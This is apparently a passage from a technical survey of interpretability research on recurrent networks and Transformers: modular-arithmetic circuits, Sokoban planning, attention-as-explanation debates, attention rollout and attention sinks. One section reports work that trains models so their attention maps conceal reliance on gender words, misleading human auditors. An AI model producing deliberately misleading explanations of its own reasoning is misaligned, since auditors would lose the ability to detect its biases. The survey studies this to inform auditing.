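For one arithmetic task, researchers can follow the calculation through the weights. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a plain recurrent network with 256 units to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and the network learned to solve the rest.

It did so by turning numbers into angles. Think of a clock face with 113 marks. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many marks one unit covers. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles:

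cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

Sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically, because a full turn returns to the start. A candidate answer c can then be scored by cos ω(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of k, the closest wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, which is very hard to tell from 1. The closest wrong answers differ between values of k, so adding the scores for several values separates the correct answer from the others. The network used six values (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54). Rangamani removed them one after another from the output weights.

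| Values of k removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.9% (chance) |

The formula for the summed angles also matched the final hidden state, with errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. This is about as complete as explanations of trained networks get. However, parts of the weights matched values of k cleanly only in the output layer.

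This result is weak evidence that recurrence makes a network easier to interpret, though. The network takes only three steps, reading a, b and an equals sign, and earlier work had already found the same algorithm in one-layer Transformers. The solution is readable mainly because mathematicians already knew what a good solution could look like.

### A plan that researchers can read and change

Sokoban is a harder test, because a player must plan many moves ahead and a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a convolutional LSTM of the same design as the one whose channels Taufeeque and colleagues labelled. Nobody had programmed either network to plan. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the 32 cell-state values at each square to predict whether the player would later step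 onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the network used these routes, they built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short path. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long path.

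| Layer edited | Player takes long path | Same edit, random vectors | Box takes long path | Same edit, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked up to a third of the time, so some of the effect may come from just disturbing the short path. But the gap is still large, especially in the third layer. The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues forced the player to stand still for five steps, the routes they decoded became better predictions of its later moves.

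Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that build the plan. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and activate the first few squares of a path next to each box and each target. Others extend that activation one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights are stronger for going straight than for turning, so the network extends straight lines first. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it and letting an alternative grow. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

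Several experiments support this account. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the weights through which directions suppress each other left both routes active. Making the negative values at dead ends positive stopped the erasure in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 49% for channels that hold imminent ones. The account also implies that the network favours whichever path connects first, even if that path is longer. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a 13-square path and a 7-square path, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer. When the longer path was three squares from completion and the shorter was two, it chose the shorter.

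They could even repair one of the network's failures. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that extend and maintain paths by 1.2 let it solve a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed, but multiplying them by 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

Researchers have found signs of planning in Anthropic's Claude too, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an account of the weights applies to every input. Their own account is still partial, since it doesn't explain how the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen route.

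The plan's readability probably owes more to the network's board-shaped layout than to the gated memory that distinguishes an LSTM from simpler recurrent networks. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state carried over from the previous step with its average, the share of puzzles solved fell by only 21%. Doing the same to the forget gate reduced it by less than 3%. Replacing the hidden state, or any other gate, left the network unable to solve any puzzles, so the hidden state carries most of the plan from step to step.

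### When items differ in size instead of direction

The probes and edits in the Sokoban work assume that a network stores each thing along its own direction in the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found recurrent networks that don't store things this way. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, with one state instead of two.

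The smallest networks stored every position along the same directions but at different sizes. In a simplified version, the sequence A, B, C becomes

h = A + 0.1 B + 0.01 C

where each letter stands for that symbol's vector. The output layer picks A because it is by far the largest. The network then receives A as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves B as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations", since each symbol becomes accessible only after the network has peeled off the one before.

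They compared three ways of replacing one stored symbol with another. The first assumed that the network uses a separate set of directions for each position, and the second assumed a separate set for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third assumed that the network stores symbols by size instead.

| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Edit by position | Edit by neighbouring pair | Edit by size |
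|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the 64-unit networks, neither a linear probe nor a more powerful neural probe could decode the whole sequence from the state at once, either. Only probes that removed the symbols one by one succeeded. Someone relying on standard probes would have concluded that a network's state lacked most of the sequence, even though the network repeated it correctly 97% of the time.

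Csordás and colleagues still recovered the procedure by looking at the gates, which closed gradually and all together in the 64-unit network but sharply and at different times in the 1,024-unit one. The finding casts doubt on a set of tools and on negative results from them. It is uncertain how far the finding extends. The researchers suspect that LSTMs can store things in the same way but didn't test any, and onion storage suits only tasks that read items back in a fixed order.

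### Small networks or narrow tasks?

Some of these successes depended on keeping the network small. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically converts recurrent networks into Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks with bits and whole numbers. For binary addition, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which encoded the output bit and the carry bit. But the system first searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights, and then looks for clusters. Researchers can't apply this whole procedure to a network already trained for another purpose.

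Elsewhere, the narrowness of the task mattered more than the size of the network. Weiss and colleagues extracted accurate ten-state automata from networks with 500 units per layer, yet couldn't finish extracting one from a bracket-matching LSTM with only 50. Smaller networks can even be harder to interpret. Linear tools failed on the smallest GRUs because 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far too many for each to have its own direction in a state of 64 numbers. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) met the same problem in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*. On one of their memory tasks, their predicted mechanism closely matched the weights of 128-unit networks, but 64-unit networks packed the stored values into overlapping directions and the comparison failed.

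This crowding is likely to be worse in a language model, which has far more to remember than nine symbols. None of the networks in this section had learned to predict ordinary text. The email LSTM read an alphabet of only 38 characters, far smaller than the vocabulary of a word-level language model. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends automaton extraction to very large and even infinite alphabets, which removes one obstacle, but the number of states is a harder one. A network that tracks just 20 independent yes-or-no facts needs an automaton with 2²⁰ states, or about a million, so even a perfectly accurate extraction could be too large for anyone to read.

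## Do attention weights explain a model's prediction?

Extracting a recurrent network's procedure takes a lot of work. Attention weights seem to offer a much easier way to explain a prediction, because a researcher can colour each word of a text by its weight and take the darkest words as the reasons. In 2019 researchers began to argue about whether this is justified.

Most of the early experiments used LSTMs, not Transformers. Engineers had been adding attention layers to recurrent networks since 2014, three years before the Transformer. In a typical design, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which is a pair of LSTMs reading the text in opposite directions, produces a hidden state hₜ for each word. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ. The weights sum to 1, and the classifier receives only the weighted average:

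c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The hidden states play the role that value vectors play in a Transformer. There is only one attention weight per word, which is far less to inspect than the 144 attention patterns of GPT-2 small. But each hidden state hₜ depends on every word in the text, so a large weight at position t doesn't necessarily mean that word t mattered.

### Different weights, same prediction

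Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared attention's ranking of the words with each measure's ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

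On IMDB film reviews, a BiLSTM's attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Agreement with the gradient was much higher when a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the BiLSTM. The ranges in the table cover the two classes.

| Task | τ with gradient, BiLSTM | τ with gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
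| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to produce different predictions. In one negative review, the BiLSTM attended strongly to "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave nearly the same prediction. They found such weights for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably settle the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the output.

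### Why the weights can matter so little

Suppose a BiLSTM reads "truly dull film" and carries information from "dull" into all three hidden states. The classifier computes the probability of a negative review as σ(3a − b), where (a, b) is the weighted average of the hidden states. The numbers are invented.

| Vectors for "truly", "dull", "film" | Weights | Average | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
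| Mixed: (0.98, 0.20), (1.00, 0.20), (0.99, 0.22) | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | (1.00, 0.20) | 94% |
| Mixed: the same | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | (0.98, 0.20) | 94% |
| Separate: (0, 0.20), (1, 0.20), (0, 0.22) | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | (0.90, 0.20) | 92% |
| Separate: the same | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | (0.05, 0.20) | 49% |

A heatmap could highlight either "dull" or "truly" without changing the prediction if each word's vector also contains information about the other word. If each vector represents only its own word, moving the weight from "dull" to "truly" removes the evidence for the prediction.

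Each hidden state can be written as hₜ = m + dₜ, where m is the part they all share. Changing the attention weights from α to α′ changes the weighted average by the sum of (α′ₜ − αₜ)dₜ. The shared part cancels because each set of weights sums to 1. The weights therefore matter only to the extent that the hidden states differ, and in a two-class classifier like this one, only differences along the single direction the classifier uses affect the prediction.

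In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how alike real LSTM states are by averaging the cosine between each state and the mean state. The average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. Real states are less alike than those in the example, but much more alike than random vectors.

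They then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar hidden states. On IMDB, similarity fell to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights did change the new models' predictions. The attention maps also became more plausible. Ordinary LSTMs had put 28.6% of their attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, and human judges preferred the new model's maps for 72.3% of Yelp samples. The attention layer had not changed, so at least part of the problem came from the LSTM underneath.

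### Removing what gets the most attention

A less demanding test is whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it averages by their importance to the prediction, regardless of which words each vector carries information about. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their recurrent models used GRUs and sorted texts into five or ten classes.

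In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in under 3%. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically attend to only a handful of sentences. A text can contain several sentences that each support the same answer.

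Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Neither order gave short explanations, since models attending to individual words often kept their decision until most of the words were gone.

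Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder at all. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients, or better, but the word-level models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate.

### Must the alternative come from a trained model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with gradients but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result. Because no trained model had produced the alternative weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't consider them a rival explanation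 of a model's behavior. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

They proposed four tests for LSTM classifiers:

- *Fix all the weights to be equal.* On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
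- *Retrain from different random starting weights.* Attention on the Stanford sentiment data stayed fairly stable across eight models, but for patients without diabetes it already varied widely, so large differences there mean less.
- *Train an adversary.* They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while attending differently.
- *Give the weights to a simpler network.* This network sees each word in isolation and must use the weights supplied to it.

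Adversaries did exist. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.906 against the original's 0.902, with clearly different attention, though producing different weights was harder than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. The adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides for the simpler network, as these F1 scores show:

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford sentiment | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
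| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

This is good evidence that ordinary training makes attention put more weight on informative words. It is weaker evidence about what the LSTM did with those words, because the weights helped a different network.

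Other researchers later questioned the correlation test too. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes work by Neely and colleagues that found only slight agreement among explanation methods in general. If the standard measures disagree with each other, attention's disagreement with one of them is only weak evidence that attention doesn't explain a prediction.

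### Training attention to hide what a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from words they relied on. They added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − s)

Here s is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ at s = 0.5 but only 0.01λ at s = 0.01. One task was to classify short biographies as those of physicians or surgeons, in data where gender words helped. The three models tested were a BiLSTM; a model that attends directly to word vectors; and BERT, an early Transformer from Google.

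| Model | Attention on gender words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy with gender words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 51.4% → 4.6% | 96.3% → 96.2% | 93.8% |
| BiLSTM | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, average over heads | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |

The accuracy gaps are small here, but another task gives clearer evidence. When the label was the gender of the pronouns, the penalised BiLSTM scored 100% with almost no attention on them, compared with 63.3% for a BiLSTM given text without them. The method worked less well for the BiLSTM on film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, where the penalty lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%. BERT's accuracy stayed at about 91%.

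The BiLSTM could use pronouns while giving them little attention because recurrence had already copied their information to neighbouring positions. When Pruthi and colleagues set attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, while the model with only word vectors fell to about 50%. That model had learned larger vectors for the pronouns to make up for their small attention weights. BERT's attention weights could also be made misleading, even though the researchers had blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, so recurrence isn't necessary for this effect.

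They also showed three graduate students predictions from the physician-or-surgeon BiLSTMs, with words highlighted by attention. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced 0%, yet they still rated the highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention. Three people is a very small sample, and nobody has to train a model this way. But the result is serious for auditors, because a developer could manipulate attention to conceal bias.

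### Is sparser attention easier to interpret?

Softmax gives every word some weight, so attention maps look blurry. Sparsemax instead chooses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the scores, which often makes many of them exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, while softmax leaves about a third of the weight on the last two. One might hope that the few words with nonzero weight are the ones that matter.

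*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a BiLSTM and a small Transformer with two layers and one head per layer. The table gives the average τ between attention and the importance of input words, measured by gradient (G) and by leave-one-out (L).

| Model | IMDB, G | IMDB, L | News, G | News, L | Stanford, G | Stanford, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
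| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Sparsity didn't reliably help, and it lowered the Transformer's agreement with the gradient on all three datasets. But in the BiLSTM on IMDB, it raised the agreement between attention and the importance of the hidden states from 0.77 to 0.98. A sparse map can therefore show which few hidden states matter, but each of those states still depends on many words. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparsity useful under a different measure.

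The table also compares the two architectures directly. The Transformer's attention is much closer to word importance than the BiLSTM's when importance is measured by gradient. It is no closer when importance is measured by leave-one-out, and is further away on two datasets with softmax.

### What carries over to Transformers

Recurrent networks, often with an attention layer on top, appear in more than half of the experimental studies that Bibal and colleagues list. Results from such studies, like those in "Attention is not Explanation", can't show that a Transformer is harder to interpret than an LSTM. Several of them suggest that recurrence was part of the reason attention weights explained predictions poorly. Transformers have a related problem, since their layers also mix information between positions.

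The task matters too. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues found that changing learned weights substantially hurts performance in tasks that depend on a second text, such as translation, and in self-attention networks. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method of training an adversary failed to produce different attention for question answering and sentence-pair inference.

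Attention weights can help explain the predictions of recent language models if some heads count more than others. Averaging attention over all heads often gives inaccurate results, so in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn a coefficient for each head that reflects how well its weights predict the effect of deleting parts of the text. In one example, a head in Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three field-goal distances that the answer mentioned, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Once the coefficients are set, the weighted sum of attention identifies influential passages about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new answer.

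Without such calibration, results vary widely. *ICE* (2026) scores explanations by a win rate and treats anything below 50% as misleading. In one set of its tests, attention in GPT-2 scored 44.0% on IMDB and 70.8% on news, and attention in Llama 3.2 scored 86.4% on sentence pairs. Nearly a third of the English deletion tests scored below 50%, mostly for gradients, which Jain and Wallace had used to judge attention. How closely an explanation matched human judgement was almost uncorrelated with how faithful it was.

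Both sides of the original dispute can accept that attention weights record exactly how a layer averaged its vectors, and that a large weight is a reason to test a word's influence, not proof of it. Jain and Wallace allowed that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their adversarial attention distributions should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the question as contested and noted that earlier studies had mostly tested encoder models on classification. It added experiments on GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT models that redistributed 16% to 24% of the attention and checked whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted.

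## Why are attention patterns harder to read when layers are stacked?

The attention classifiers built on LSTMs had one layer of attention weights, applied after recurrence had already mixed information from different words. A Transformer uses attention to do the mixing and repeats it in every layer. Only the first layer's weights connect vectors that each represent one word, because later layers work on vectors that already combine several.

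*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to the vector at each position. After the first layer, the word at that position contributed a median of 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, a different word contributed the most at about 30% of positions.

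Even in the last layer, a learned linear map recovered the original word at 93% of positions when choosing among the words of the same sentence. The word printed beside a row of a deep attention map is therefore usually still present in the vector at that position, but as a small part of it.

### Tracing the weights back to words

Reading a deep layer properly requires following every route from a position back to the input. In a 12-layer Transformer with a causal mask, there are 167,960 routes from the tenth position to the first word, even counting all the heads in a layer as one.

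Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of adding up the routes. Both average a layer's heads into one table of weights, W. Both then add the identity matrix I, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the share of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the entries along each route and sums these products over all routes, which for two layers gives the matrix product A₂A₁. Attention flow treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow between the position and each word.

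Take the text "dogs that bark" and two layers with invented weights. In layer 1, "that" gives 0.8 of its attention to "dogs" and 0.2 to itself, while "bark" gives 0.4 to "dogs" and 0.6 to itself. In layer 2, "bark" gives 0.1 to "dogs", 0.8 to "that" and 0.1 to itself. With the residual stream included, "bark" draws on "dogs" by three routes:

| Route from "bark" back to "dogs" | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Product | Smaller value |
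|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the position of "dogs" | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Through the position of "that" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Through the position of "bark" | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The same calculation for the other two words gives:

| Importance for "bark" after layer 2 | dogs | that | bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
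| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Flow | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Layer 2 gives "that" by far the largest weight, but both methods rank "dogs" above it because the vector at "that" already contained information from "dogs". The methods differ on whether "dogs" or "bark" itself ranks first. Adding up the smaller values gives the correct flow here only because the three routes share no connections. Routes in deeper networks do share connections, so computing flow there requires the full algorithm.

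Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared how much this changed the prediction with how highly each method ranked the word. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
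| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The plain weights did well only in the first layer, where they still connect words. On a larger pretrained sentiment classifier, however, no method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14.

Both methods ignore the feed-forward blocks and the differences between heads, and they assume that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally. They also can't represent one word's contribution cancelling another's. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that nobody had tested them against judgements of relevance made independently of the network.

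Abnar and Zuidema worked with an encoder, and warned that a decoder's causal mask would bias both rollout and flow towards early tokens. *RIFT* (2026) compared the two methods with causal effects on 576 prompts from four decoder models. Its own method scores each token only by the strongest route. In every planned comparison, this method's average correlation with the causal effects was 0.23 to 0.88 higher than that of rollout, flow or plain distance between tokens.

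### Large weights on small vectors

Within a single layer, too, the weight is only one of two factors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = αᵢ₁f(x₁) + αᵢ₂f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙf(xₙ)

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector x after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as much. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token as four times more important.

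This happens with the separator tokens that BERT's input format places after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that separators received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1.6% under an even spread. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of αf(x) instead and found that separators contributed little. Across heads and texts, larger weights on separators tended to fall on shorter vectors f(x) (correlation −0.69).

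For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and in an average head the vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. Weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens and, to a lesser extent, punctuation. A heatmap of weights also doesn't show that common words contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter, since their attention weights are hardly related to their frequency.

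Length is also an imperfect measure of importance. Two vectors of length 2 with equal weights and opposite directions cancel completely, yet both would look important.

### Different weights, identical output

Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's output often doesn't determine its weights. For a text of n tokens, the output at one position is aT, where a is the row of n weights and T has one row f(xⱼ) for each token. The argument runs as follows:

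1. Every row of T has passed through the head's value vectors, which have only d numbers each, so the rank of T is at most d.
2. If n is greater than d, some rows of T are combinations of others. There are then nonzero vectors u with uT = 0, and (a + u)T = aT.
3. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of u must sum to 0. This removes at most one dimension and leaves at least n − d − 1.
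4. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough u always meets this condition.

Suppose a head has one dimension and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 highlight the middle token, while weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 highlight the two at the ends, yet both give an output of 2. The two sets of weights differ by 0.2 × (1, −2, 1), which adds nothing to the output.

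Heads in BERT and GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions. On a 1,000-token text, a head's attention weights at the last position can therefore vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing its output. Splitting a layer into heads adds to this number, since a single head with 768 dimensions would guarantee only 231 such directions.

Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the attention weights that T maps to zero and call the result "effective attention." In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and correlates with it less and less as texts grow longer. The peak on separators in the middle layers disappears. Effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps them as proportions.

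The proof takes the attention weights as given, and *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objected that this ignores how queries and keys produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection about weights that no trained model had computed. The range of alternative weights also narrows when a head concentrates on one token, because weights near zero can barely decrease. The proof therefore undermines readings of diffuse patterns more than readings of sharp ones.

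### Weight parked on the first token

In many decoder models, the most prominent feature of an attention pattern is a bright first column, which shows heavy attention to the first token, even though that token usually carries little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

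Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They were trying to save memory by discarding the keys and values of old tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. Keeping the first four and the latest 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

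Xiao and colleagues traced this to softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later position can see the first token, so it is a convenient place for the surplus. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of nine other tokens a score of 0. The first token then receives 94% of the attention. If one of the other tokens scores 9 instead, it receives 98%, and the first token's share falls to 2%.

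Attention to the first token can work as an off switch for a head when that token's value vector is short. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats this attention to the first token, called an attention sink, as an implicit gate. If the first token's value vector is close to zero and its attention weight is s, the head's output is about 1 − s times what it would be if the head attended only to the other tokens. At s = 0.94, the head is nearly off, although its heatmap shows a strong preference for the first token.

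Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require softmax models to form attention sinks. One such task is to output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. Any sufficiently accurate one-layer softmax model must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at the non-trigger positions. A model whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

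Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit mixing. A head that attends to the first token adds little from other words, which keeps the vectors at different positions distinct. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the start token. They expected larger models to need more protection from mixing, and in the Llama 3.1 family the share of heads with strong sinks rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Size and depth may therefore explain much of why large models' attention patterns are hard to read, even within one family of designs.

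The effect of text length is less clear. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token texts and many more in models trained on longer texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the share of sinks. The share fell from 46% to between 1% and 13% when they left early positions out of the training objective. They concluded that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

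Deleting the first column from a heatmap isn't always safe. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites recent evidence that the sink carries global information that affects the output. There is also no single mechanism to correct for. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, but each is absent from some other model that still has sinks. Rollout has the same problem. In six language models, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found that a few unimportant tokens dominated the rollout maps, and that maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart.

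### Borrowing a gate from the LSTM

If a sink is a makeshift switch, a real switch should make it unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output Y by a gate computed from the current position's vector X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

This gate has the same form as an LSTM's output gate. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Other versions of the gate reduced that share less, to 30.1% when all heads used the same gate and 36.4% when the gate ignored the input. Sun and colleagues also found that gating cut the share of sinks in their own models, from 46% to 4.5%.

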